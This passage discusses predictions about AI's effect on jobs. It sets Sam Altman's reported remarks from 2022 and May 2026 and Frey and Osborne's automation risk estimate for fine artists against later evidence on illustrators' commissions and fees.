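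In his 2022 post on DALL-E 2, Altman suggested that it might be an early example of AI's effect on jobs. City AM's *Delighted to be wrong* reports that in May 2026 he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, though he added that it still might. He was talking about office jobs in general, so his remark is not evidence that illustrators are doing well. It does show that predictions of rapid job losses can be wrong, as can predictions that jobs are safe.

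The events of 2022 weakened the claim that creative jobs were safe, but most of the evidence against it came later, from freelance records and surveys. None of these studies shows an image generator taking over an illustrator's whole job, so Frey and Osborne's 4.2% risk for fine artists could still be right. But that figure was a poor guide to what would happen to commissions and fees.
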